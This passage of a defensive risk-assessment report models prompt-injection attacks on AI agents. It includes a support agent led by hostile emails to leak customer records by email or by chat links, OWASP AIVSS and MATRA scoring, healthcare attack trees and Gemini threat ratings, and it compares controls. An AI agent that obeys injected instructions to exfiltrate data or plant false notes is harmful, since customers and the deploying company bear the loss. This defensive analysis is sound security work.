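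### A factorisation that needs fewer numbers

A full Bayesian network needs a probability for each node under every combination of its parents' states, which is a lot for experts to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) uses a smaller model. The paper covers attackers who use AI, not attacks on AI agents, but the method applies to both.

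They divide an attack into necessary steps *s₁* to *sₙ*, and start from the product rule:

*P(s) = ∏ P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)*

They then ask experts to condition each step only on the previous one and on *B*, the score of the attacker's AI system on a benchmark:

*P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)*

The shortcut is exact if an attacker can reach a step only by getting through all the earlier ones. This is true of the support agent's path, since R requires F and F requires E. The shortcut can fail if a step could also succeed without the earlier ones, and the experts would then have to read *sᵢ₋₁* as "the attack has got through every step up to this point".

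Including *B* accounts for part of the dependence between steps. A more capable AI system may make several steps easier at once, and the estimates for all those steps change with its score. For the support agent, the model's version could serve the same purpose, with separate values of F, R and the exits for each version.

Murray and colleagues caution that their network "cannot be used for arbitrary inference", such as calculating the probability that one step succeeds given that another has. It gives the overall probability of a successful attack, so it could produce the 10.1% but not the table of updated probabilities above. An analyst who wants to use evidence from an attack in progress needs a network that supports this kind of inference.

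The experts also give ranges for their estimates, and a program repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a range for the total. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure when one step is poorly known. If F could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, the support agent's probability of disclosure runs from 2.5% to 25%, so quoting 10.1% would imply far too much precision. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

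### Does a probability mean anything against an attacker who adapts?

Unlike dice, an attacker can read the agent's replies, change the email and try again. F may still have a fixed value, and a probability calculated from it may still be meaningful.

There is good evidence that the success rate depends on the attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models and learns from their responses. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a test against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in a small share. Neither result is a general success rate for prompt injection against GPT-5.1.

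Two models can swap places in a ranking when the attacker is able to adapt. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that, among the 15 models Cisco tested, GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of single-message attacks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 3.6%. When the attacker could continue the conversation, GPT-5.4 failed on 24.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 16.2%. These attackers talked to the models directly, which is easier than planting text in a web page. But the support agent answers its email, so an attacker can hold a conversation with it too.

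Suppose the attacker emailing the support agent learns from each reply and raises F by 0.05 with every email, from 0.2 on the first to 0.65 on the tenth. The first email has a 10.1% chance of causing a disclosure. Over ten emails, the chance of at least one disclosure is 91%, compared with 65% if the attempts are independent and 20% if the email always or never works, given the same 10.1% chance on the first email.

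The probability of an attack path can be meaningful if the analyst specifies which attacker it describes. For example, the analyst can use tests to roughly estimate the chance that someone with ten attempts, no inside knowledge and today's published techniques gets the records. The number expresses the analyst's uncertainty about the event, which doesn't have to be random in the way that a dice roll is. The analyst needs a separate estimate for an attacker who makes a hundred attempts or owns a copy of the system to practice on.

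*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) adds that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If an analyst predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, everyone can see the mistake, whereas a "significant" rise could mean almost anything. Numbers also let readers see which step two experts disagree about.

This seems right, but estimates still go out of date, and a precise description of the attacker doesn't help if the company faces a different one. For example, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but on 3.77% of attacks on average in OpenAI's indirect tests. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks in training, so the lower figure partly measures resistance to an attacker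 the model was trained against.

If attackers will keep trying until something works, the cost of finding a working attack may be a more useful measure than the chance that one attempt succeeds. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports this cost for jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests in a given field. Finding one cost under $300 on each of two leading models, while more than $14,000 of searching found none on two others. A similar figure for hostile emails would let the company compare what an attack would cost a thief with what its customer records are worth to them, without guessing how many times the thief will try.

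## Rating the risk of a whole attack

A company can't judge the risk of an attack from its probability alone, since a likely attack may do little damage. Many security teams rate the risk of one flaw at a time, which can overstate or understate the risk of an attack with several steps.

Suppose three people each review one part of the support agent. The first finds that the model sometimes follows instructions in customers' emails, and rates this moderate because the model can only write text. The second finds that the agent may read every customer's record, and also rates this moderate because no outsider has that access. The third finds that the chat client loads linked images, and rates this minor. Each rating is defensible, but together the three flaws let a stranger take the customer database. A flaw that is severe on its own can also pose little risk in context. If a bug lets anyone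 run code on a server, the attacker gains very little when that server is an empty test machine that can't connect to anything else.

### What CVSS measures

The usual scale for a single flaw is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0.0 to 10.0. This allows only 101 different scores (Sophos, *Prioritizing patching*). FIRST, an association of security teams, maintains the standard. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) defines version 4.0, which has four groups of metrics. The Base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and wherever the software runs. The other three cover current threats, the user's environment and supplemental information.

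The security company Rapid7 (2023) lists the factors in the exploitability part of the score: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on special conditions, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. The impact part covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, first for the flawed system and then for other systems that the attack reaches. The impact on other systems is useful for rating attacks on agents, because a manipulated agent mostly harms what it is connected to.

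A CVSS score normally describes one flaw, but FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also covers chains of flaws. Once an analyst has noticed that two flaws connect, they can score the chain as if it were a single flaw, using the access that the first step requires and the damage that the last step does. Suppose one flaw lets anyone on the internet learn a staff password but nothing else, and another gives full control of a server to anyone logged in as staff. Scored separately, the first has a low impact and the second requires privileges. The chain requires no privileges and ends in full control, so it deserves a higher score than either flaw.

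CVSS scores also distinguish poorly between attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks with four common metrics, including CVSS. The average scores varied little, even though the attacks were quite different. Metrics with more general factors separated them better.

One likely reason is that the Base group leaves out the user's environment, which almost entirely determines the damage from a prompt injection. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi accept the finding for CVSS version 3.1 but argue that the remedy is to score complete attack paths, which also differ in their other steps.

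### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises a flaw's CVSS score according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security vendor Spektion still described it as the current version in mid-2026.

The analyst gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changes of identity, contact with other agents and ability to modify itself. OWASP then calculates the score in two steps:

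*uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten features / 10) × threat multiplier*

*AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor*

The uplift is a fraction of the difference between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit (the default) and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defenses, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

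In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The attack is difficult and its direct impact is small, so its CVSS score is only 2.1. The ten features add up to 6.5, and nothing mitigates the attack:

*uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98*

*AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 ≈ 7.1*

The flaw's rating rises from Low to High. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by removing tools or adding human oversight, because the agent's abilities contribute more to the score than the flaw does.

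This is sensible advice, but the score is less good at ranking. OWASP works through ten examples, which fall into the severity bands as follows:

| Band | By CVSS | By AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (9.0–10.0) | 3 | 7 |
| High (7.0–8.9) | 3 | 3 |
| Medium (4.0–6.9) | 3 | 0 |
| Low (0.1–3.9) | 1 | 0 |

OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so these ten risks fall into only two groups under AIVSS, compared with four under CVSS. The risks are meant to be serious, and none of the examples includes a mitigation. But with strong mitigations, all ten would score between 4.7 and 6.7, in the Medium band.

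The formula also gives high scores to flaws that do not lead to a loss. In the assistant above, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.0, meaning no impact, would score 6.3. The ten features describe the agent in general, not the route from this flaw to a loss. The features can also miss important permissions. An agent with read-only tools gets 0 for tools, even if those tools can read every customer's record.

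### MATRA

MATRA, which Van hamme and colleagues published in May 2026, starts from possible harms and works back to the ways an attacker could cause them. It has four stages, shown here with the OpenClaw deployment at the small booking service:

1. *System analysis.* The analyst draws a diagram of how data flows through the system and lists the assets. There were seven, including the developer's API keys, the agent's memory, the customer database and the customers themselves, whom an attacker could deceive with messages from the agent.
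2. *Impact assessment.* The analyst picks threat sources that have a motive and a way in, which here were a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. The system's owner then rates how bad it would be for each asset to lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means a quick recovery, and High means a long or impossible one. This produced nine impact scenarios, eight of them High.
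3. *Attack trees.* Each scenario splits into objectives that must all succeed. The theft of customer data has two, manipulating the model and getting the data out. Under each objective come techniques, such as indirect prompt injection, and under each technique come vectors, the specific ways of using it in this system, such as a support email.
4. *Risk rating.* The analyst rates each vector's likelihood, combines these ratings into one for the scenario and then brings in the impact.

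A vector's likelihood depends on two judgments. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the vector requires. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls. A table combines the two:

| Capability fit | Residual likelihood Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
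| High | Moderate | High | High |

Within an objective, MATRA takes the highest rating, since an attacker will choose the easiest vector. Across objectives it takes the lowest, since the attacker has to achieve all of them, including the hardest:

*likelihood of scenario = min over objectives (max over vectors in that objective)*

The final score is likelihood times impact, with Low, Moderate and High counting as 1, 2 and 3. The possible scores are therefore 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9.

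### The OpenClaw scores

For the theft of customer data by a malicious customer, the researchers compared three configurations:

| Configuration | Manipulating the model | Getting the data out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | 9 |
| Agent's commands run in a sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, email allow-list and output cleaning | High | Low | 3 |

The sandbox stops the agent from sending data out with a command-line program. But the email tool and the Telegram client, which loads linked images, both run outside the sandbox. Either exit is enough to keep the second objective at High. The allow-list restricts whom the agent can email, and the output cleaning removes or rewrites links that contain data before a message reaches Telegram. Adding only one of these defenses would leave the score at 9, because the score depends on the easiest exit.

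The rating for manipulating the model stays High throughout because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails. The improvement comes entirely from limiting what a manipulated agent can do.

The tree has no separate objective for step R, in which the support agent reads the records. An analyst would have to add one to give credit for a rule that lets the agent read only the sender's record.

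The score of 3 also depends on how much skill the researchers think the attack takes. They rate a malicious customer's capability as Low. In the table above, good controls reduce a vector's likelihood to Low only if its capability fit is Moderate or lower, so the researchers must have judged that getting the data out takes at least moderate skill. If they had judged that any customer could do it, the same controls would have left the likelihood at Moderate and the score at 6.

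The accidental corruption of booking records initially scores 6 because the researchers rate a wrong command from the model as Moderate and its execution by the database as High. A read-only database role reduces the second rating to Low and the score to 3. In a third scenario, a competitor plants instructions on a web page that make the agent overload the database with expensive queries. Query limits reduce this score from 9 to 3. The sandbox doesn't help in either scenario because the agent needs database access to do its job.

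The lowest possible score for a High impact is 3, so MATRA gives a theft the same score whether a control makes it unlikely or impossible.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge several limits of MATRA. A tree contains only the attacks the analyst knows or finds in a catalog, although its structure shows where a newly discovered technique belongs. The likelihoods come from expert judgment, and test results or operating logs could improve them. The researchers have tried MATRA only on a single-agent system, and it doesn't cover privacy threats as such.

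They also concede that the rule may underestimate the risk when there are several moderate paths. If three independent exits each work 40% of the time, at least one works 78% of the time, yet the rule rates the three together no higher than one alone. As a partial remedy, they recommend looking at all the feasible vectors as well as the score. The sandbox does help when all the vectors are considered, since it closes one of the exits.

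### Rating an outcome by its most plausible path

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, apply a similar rule to their healthcare assistant. The study appeared in March 2026 and uses scales from 1 to 5. They rate the likelihood of an attack path by how much technical skill and how much knowledge of medical procedures it requires. Each outcome then gets the likelihood of its most plausible path:

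| Outcome | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorized medical procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The most plausible path to misdiagnosis is a direct prompt injection, which requires no medical knowledge or special access. Tampering with the model itself could cause the same harm, but its likelihood score is only 2 or 3, so it doesn't affect the overall rating. An unauthorized procedure usually requires both injecting a prompt (4) and manipulating the program that assigns tasks (2 to 3). Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the procedure's likelihood 3, which is close to what MATRA's rule of taking the hardest objective would give.

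Unlike an average over all the paths, the method doesn't make a system look safer whenever the analyst thinks of another far-fetched attack. It also shows how a fix would change the risk. If the hospital blocked prompt injection completely, the most likely remaining path to a misdiagnosis would be through badly isolated user sessions, with a likelihood of 3, or 4 for an insider. The score would fall from 20 to 15, or stay at 20 for an insider. Nagaraja and Bahsi note more generally that a less likely path can become the main risk once a system is hardened.

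The researchers assigned the ratings themselves and had not yet checked them with medical and security professionals, though they planned to. They also planned to add CVSS or other metrics to make finer distinctions.

### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) rates 14 threats to people who use Google's Gemini assistants, including the calendar attack that streamed a victim's camera over Zoom. The paper adapts its method from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in cars.

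A threat's impact is the highest of its financial, operational, safety and privacy ratings. For example, opening the windows of someone's home is rated severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the people inside. The overall impact is therefore critical.

The likelihood is an average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. For most of the threats, the scores are as follows:

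| Factor | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defenses work inside) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 2 |
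| Average | 2.5: very likely | 1.17: unlikely |

A matrix then combines likelihood and impact. Before mitigation, four of the 14 threats were critical (the video streaming, the opened windows, the theft of emails and a worm), two were very high, four high, three medium and one low. The paper gives the share rated high or above as 73%, but ten out of 14 is 71%. After mitigation, six threats were medium, four low and four very low.

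These later ratings are estimates that Nassi and colleagues didn't test with new attacks. They apply to the defenses that the researchers propose, such as isolating agents from one another and comparing a session with and without outside content. Google reported deploying a somewhat different set, including classifiers that detect injections, stricter handling of links, and more requests for user confirmation.

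A small change in one score would also change the result after mitigation, because the average is 1.17 and "unlikely" ends just below 1.2. If an attacker needed one ordinary graphics processor instead of a cluster, the equipment score would rise by one point and the average would rise to 1.33, which counts as moderately likely. All six medium threats would then be rated high.

Averaging works poorly when an attacker has to meet every requirement. An attack that required a team of experts but was as easy as possible in every other respect would average 2.5 and count as very likely. MATRA avoids this by using the rating of the hardest objective. The six factors also don't measure how often Gemini follows the hostile text. The demonstrations show that it can, but the ratings would be the same whether it did so every time or one time in fifty.

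### Can analysts multiply labels?

All these ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank things without showing how far apart they are. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, the page of a scoring tool, objects that a CVSS step from 2.0 to 5.0 isn't necessarily the same size as one from 4.0 to 7.0. The tool therefore sorts and bins scores but does no arithmetic with them.

On the healthcare scale, the ranking of attacks depends on numbers chosen for convenience. An attack with likelihood 4 and impact 4 scores 16, so it ranks above one with likelihood 3 and impact 5, which scores 15. But an impact of 5 can mean deaths, which is arguably far more than a quarter worse than an impact of 4. If the analyst numbered the top impact level 10 instead of 5, the levels would stay in the same order, but the second attack would score 30 and rank first.

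OWASP concedes part of this objection. It warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the difference between 5 and 6 need not equal the difference between 9 and 10. Yet the AIVSS formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10, multiplies the result by a sum of ten ordinal ratings and adds the product to the CVSS score. It is hard to see why these steps are valid if averaging the results is not. OWASP is also working on a method based on decision trees, which would lead to an action without arithmetic.

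Van hamme and colleagues defend expert ratings on the grounds that their scales are deliberately coarse and anyone can inspect the rating at each node. They want to compare risks and set priorities, not to predict losses. A reviewer who doubts the rating of 9 for data theft can see that it depends on two exits and argue about those, which is harder with a single number from an expert.

This defense works for some of the results. Taking a maximum or a minimum uses only the order of the ratings, so the objection doesn't apply to MATRA's likelihoods. It also doesn't apply to MATRA's comparisons before and after a control, because the impact is High in both cases and only the likelihood changes. The four healthcare outcomes stay in the same order however the levels are numbered, since each is at least as likely and at least as harmful as the next one down. Multiplying the ratings is therefore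 unnecessary there, but harmless. The objection applies more strongly to the Gemini likelihoods because they average six ordinal scores with different meanings.

Coarse ratings aren't enough to compare two attacks when one is more likely and the other more harmful. MATRA gives a score of 3 both to a likely attack with a low impact and to an unlikely one with a high impact, but whether they are equally bad depends on how much worse a high impact is. Coarse scales also produce ties. For example, eight of the nine OpenClaw scenarios have a High impact, so they can score only 3, 6 or 9. A fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the risk has gone, so the company can't compare it with the price of the controls. To make that comparison, it needs estimates of probabilities and of losses in money, even if they are rough.

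## Choosing controls that break the paths

A company can rarely afford every control that might help, so it needs to know which ones would stop the attack it is worried about. An attack tree or graph helps by showing which steps the attacker can't skip.

### Cut sets and choke points

A cut set is a set of steps whose removal breaks every modelled path to an outcome. It is minimal if every step in it is needed, so that leaving out any one of them reopens a path. For the disclosure of customer records, the support agent has four minimal cut sets:

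- E alone (the hostile email enters the context)
- F alone (the model follows it)
- R alone (the agent reads other customers' records)
- X1 and X2 together (the records leave by email or through the staff chat)

X1 alone isn't a cut set, because the records can still leave through the chat. E and X1 together are a cut set but not a minimal one, since blocking E alone is enough.

A choke point is a single step that many or all paths pass through. E, F and R are on every path to disclosure, so each is a cut set by itself. Blocking a choke point that isn't on every path leaves the remaining paths open.

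The cut sets change if the company also wants to prevent the false refund, in which the agent posts a false note in the chat (N) and an employee pays the refund (P). Blocking E or F alone is still enough because both outcomes depend on each of them. Blocking R alone isn't, since the refund attack never touches the customer records. If the company blocks R or both exits instead of E or F, it would also have to block N or P.

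A control removes a step from the graph only if it blocks that step completely. Nobody knows how to make a model ignore every hostile instruction, so the company can make F, a choke point, less likely to succeed but can't remove it.

### Finding the cheapest cut

Suppose the company estimates what it would cost per year to block each step:

| Step | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| E | Accept no email from strangers | $500,000 |
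| F | None that works completely | – |
| R | Limit the agent's database role to the sender's own record | $15,000 |
| X1 | Let the agent reply only by filling in fixed templates | $40,000 |
| X2 | Stop the chat client from loading links | $1,000 |

Letting the agent reply only to whoever wrote to it would be easier than using templates, but it wouldn't block X1, because that person may be the attacker.

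In a tree whose branches share nothing, the cheapest cut is easy to calculate. Blocking an AND node costs as much as blocking its cheapest child, because the attacker needs all of them. Blocking an OR node costs the sum of its children, because the attacker needs only one. Leaving out F, the cheapest cut for the support agent costs

*min(500,000, 15,000, 40,000 + 1,000) = $15,000*

so the company should limit the database role.

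This method can fail when one control blocks several steps. Suppose a program that checks all outgoing messages could close both exits for $14,500. The tree calculation would add $14,500 at X1 to $1,000 for the cheaper control at X2, giving $15,500, so the database role would still look cheapest. But the program also closes X2, so the $1,000 is unnecessary and the program alone is the cheapest cut. *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs* (Albanese, Jajodia and Noel, 2012) makes a similar point about ordinary networks, where patching many machines may cost almost the same as patching one.

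When controls overlap like this, the best choice in one part of the graph depends on the choices elsewhere. Sheyner and colleagues (2002) proved in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* that finding the smallest set of attacks to prevent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In their graphs, each arrow is labeled with a kind of attack, and preventing that kind removes all its arrows.

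Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, show that the problem is equivalent to a well-known one called minimum hitting set. For each attack path, the analyst lists the controls that would break it, then looks for the smallest set with at least one control from every list. A greedy algorithm gives an approximate answer by repeatedly choosing the control that breaks the most remaining paths. Jha and his co-authors can prove a limit on how far their greedy algorithm's answer is from the best one, but it can still miss the best one. Suppose there are six paths and three controls:

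| Control | Paths it breaks |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

The greedy algorithm picks A first and then has to add both B and C to break paths 5 and 6, even though B and C alone would have broken every path.

Sheyner and colleagues also describe a fast method meant to find a minimal set, in a text that Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. The method starts with an empty set and adds attacks one at a time until the intruder can no longer succeed. As described, it finds a cut set, but not always a minimal one. For the support agent, it might add X1 and then F, although F alone would do. The analyst can fix this by going back through the set one step at a time and dropping each step that is unnecessary.

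A test of this analysis used a small network with two machines behind a firewall and an intruder who had four kinds of attack. Three of the four were essential to the intruder's success, so preventing any one of those three was enough. Preventing only the fourth left a route open, but the network's intrusion detection system would detect anyone who used it.

The difficulty of the calculation matters less for a single agent than for a large network. Twenty possible controls have about a million combinations, and a computer can check them all. Albanese and colleagues object that exact methods don't scale to large networks.

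### Settings that a company can change

An administrator can't switch off a step directly, only a condition that it depends on. Noel, Jajodia and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, therefore look for sets of initial network conditions to change that guarantee the safety of given resources. Applied to the support agent, the records can leak if

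*inbox ∧ confusable ∧ read ∧ (mail ∨ (post ∧ links))*

Here, *inbox* means that strangers can write to the agent, *confusable* that the model can mistake their text for instructions, and *read* that the agent may read every record. The agent can send free text by email (*mail*) or post it in the staff chat (*post*), where the client loads links (*links*). The system is safe if this whole expression is false:

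*¬inbox ∨ ¬confusable ∨ ¬read ∨ (¬mail ∧ (¬post ∨ ¬links))*

The four minimal sets of steps become five minimal sets of settings, because the company can close X2 either by stopping the agent from posting in the chat or by stopping the chat from loading links. If disclosure is the only concern, the company should choose whichever is cheaper. But stopping the agent from posting also prevents the false refund note, so it may be the better choice even if it costs more.

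The price of changing a setting should include what the company loses by changing it. Islam's *A Heuristic Approach to Network Hardening Using Attack Graphs* measures the cost of a change in lost availability or administrative effort. Closing the inbox would be technically easy, and almost all of the $500,000 is the value of the customer service the company would lose.

### The support agent with controls

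Many controls only make a step less likely, and cut sets give no credit for that. The company can compare these partial controls by recalculating the probability of disclosure:

| Control | Calculation | One email | Ten independent emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 10.1% | 65% |
| Halve F | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Close X1 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 5.8% | 45% |
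| Close X1 and X2 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit the database role | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0 × 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Halving F halves the risk from one email, but the risk from ten falls only from 65% to 40%. An attacker can bring it back to 65% by sending about 21, so the company gains little if writing more emails takes almost no effort.

Closing X1 removes the attacker's better exit, but more than half of the risk remains because the attacker can still use the chat. In MATRA's ratings, adding a sandbox that closed one exit didn't change the score.

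Either closing both exits or limiting the database role reduces the calculated risk to zero, but the calculation covers only the paths in the model. Suppose the analyst forgot to list a tool that lets the agent look up parcels on delivery companies' websites. An attacker could get the agent to put records into the web address it requests. If this exit works 30% of the time, closing X1 and X2 still leaves a risk of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 4.3%, for one email and 36% for ten.

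With the limited database role, the forgotten exit makes no difference, because the agent has no other customers' records to send. This depends instead on having a complete list of the ways the agent can reach customers' data. If the agent can also search old emails in the inbox, it may find other customers' names and addresses.

### Three defense strategies for a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (March 2026) is the fullest published comparison of control strategies for a system of this kind. The system is a representative design for an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. An orchestrator passes the questions to a language model, looks up health records and calls outside tools such as translators and medical knowledge bases.

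The study considers three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access to them. Each goal has its own attack–defense tree with three layers. The preconditions give the attacker a foothold, the execution steps use it, and the impact is the harm at the root. Every path requires both the preconditions and the execution, in that order.

Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step with the exploitability formula from CVSS version 3.1:

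*E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI*

The four factors are numbers for the attacker's position (AV), the attack's complexity (AC), the required privileges (PR) and user interaction (UI). The easiest possible attack scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The factors for each step come from the published ratings of a similar flaw in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

The scores then move up the tree as in MATRA, with the highest score at an OR node and the lowest at an AND node. With *P* for the preconditions and *V* for the execution step, the path's score is

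*E(path) = min(E(P), E(V))*

One adjustment gives the execution step low complexity if most of the preconditions have low complexity, and high complexity otherwise. The idea is that a foothold that is hard to establish is also hard to work from.

A control changes one or more of the four factors. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, for example, raises the privileges an attacker needs. Having a person approve an action adds a user interaction. Logging, alerts and regular key changes don't count as changing any factor, because they don't make a single successful attack harder, although they may limit the damage afterwards.

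Each control also has a burden level from 1 to 4, which combines engineering work, infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users. These levels only rank the controls.

For prompt injection aimed at medical procedures, the attacker needs one of five footholds. The easiest is a hijacked user's machine (3.89), followed by a hijacked account or a malicious user (2.84 each), an intercepted web session (2.22) and a stolen key (2.07). The study compares these portfolios:

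| Portfolio | Controls | E(P) | E(V) | Path | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | – |
| One precondition | Tie sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Precondition-first | Stronger login, short-lived sessions, known devices, narrower staff permissions, narrower keys, stronger encryption | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails-first | Clean up input text, mark off data from instructions, filter attempts to override instructions | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
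| Combined | Precondition-first, plus human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

Hardening one precondition helps only a little, because the attacker can use a hijacked account instead. Hardening all of them gives the lowest score. Guardrails alone do less but don't require changes to the rest of the platform. Adding human approval to the hardened preconditions doesn't lower the score further, since the path already has the score of its hardest part. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a benefit of the method, because it shows hospitals where they would be "double-paying". The two researchers still think approval could be a worthwhile safeguard for clinical actions.

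Adding the impact at the root gives a severity score out of 10. The score falls from 7.5 to 6.5 with one hardened precondition, to 5.9 with guardrails, and to 5.3 with either the precondition-first or the combined portfolio.

They made the same comparison for attacks on the orchestrator. The guardrails are stricter this time and include a list of permitted tasks, checks on the order of tasks, and signed messages between components. Hardening the main preconditions again gives 2.84. The other three portfolios (precondition-first, guardrails-first and combined) all give 1.62. Guardrails-first has a cost level of 2–4, and the other two have 3–4. Guardrails therefore work as well as hardened preconditions on this path, and are perhaps slightly cheaper.

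### What the healthcare scores leave out

The method gives a hospital a consistent way to record why it chose a control, and anyone can trace a changed score to the factor that changed, but the scores are much less reliable.

The inputs are mostly guesses, because they come from vulnerability ratings that describe flaws in other products, not how often this assistant would follow a hostile instruction. The effects of the controls are also assumed. CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity, so a guardrail either moves an attack from low to high or does nothing. Under these rules, marking data to distinguish it from instructions, at cost level 1, would apparently score as well alone as all three guardrails together. Experiments on separating data from instructions give no reason to expect such a large effect.

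The baseline scores also do little to distinguish the attacks, since 13 of the 15 branches in the three trees have a severity of 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge this clustering and say the scores are meant for comparing defenses, so equal scores don't imply equal risks.

The majority rule for complexity can lower a path's score when a system has more weaknesses. Four of the five footholds for prompt injection have low complexity. If the analyst discovered three more footholds, all of high complexity, there would be four of each. The paper resolves ties in favor of high complexity, so the path's score would fall from 3.89 to 2.22, even though the attacker would have three additional options. The paper calls this tie-break "conservative", but a cautious analyst would choose the higher score.

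The method also doesn't account for controls that fail together. In the precondition-first portfolio, stronger login, short-lived sessions and device checks might well run on the same identity service. If an administrator misconfigured that service, all three could stop working at once. The two easiest footholds would then be open again, and the path's score would go from 1.62 back to 3.89.

The support agent could have the same problem with filters. Suppose two filters each catch 90% of the hostile emails. If their misses are independent, only 1% of the emails get past both, and the risk of disclosure from one email falls from 10.1% to 0.1%. If the same wording gets past both, 10% get through and the risk is 1.0%, the same as with one filter.

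The cost levels are hard to use for a decision. The precondition-first portfolio contains six controls but has a cost of "2–3", because the paper reports the range of their levels rather than their sum. The single device check has a cost of 3, so a hospital that read the levels as prices would conclude that six controls cost no more than one. The study aimed to find the greatest reduction per unit of cost, which can't be calculated from levels that only rank controls.

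The levels include inconvenience to users, but not the work that the system can no longer do or does too late. This matters particularly in a hospital, because timely access to records is one of the study's three protection goals. An approval step that prevents a dangerous change to a prescription could also delay an urgent one. For the support agent, limiting the database role would affect customers who write from an address that the company doesn't have on file. If they send 3% of the emails, staff must handle 300 of every 10,000 themselves, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each.

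Finally, an attacker may turn to another path. Interference with medical procedures has five branches, including prompt injection, and an attacker needs only one of them to reach the goal. Session mismanagement, orchestration errors and model tampering also start at 3.89. An OR node takes the highest score among its branches, so even the best portfolio against prompt injection leaves the score for the whole goal at 3.89 unless its controls also lower the other branches' scores. Stronger login controls might lower some of them. But the comparison of portfolios covers one path at a time, so it can't show how much safer patients would be.

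### Does the ranking survive other inputs?

Rough numbers can still support a decision if the same control ranks first for every plausible set of inputs. To check this, an analyst can change one input at a time and look for the value at which two controls swap ranks. If that value is plausible, the ranking isn't reliable. The analyst should also change the structure of the model, for instance by adding a route or assuming that two events depend on each other.

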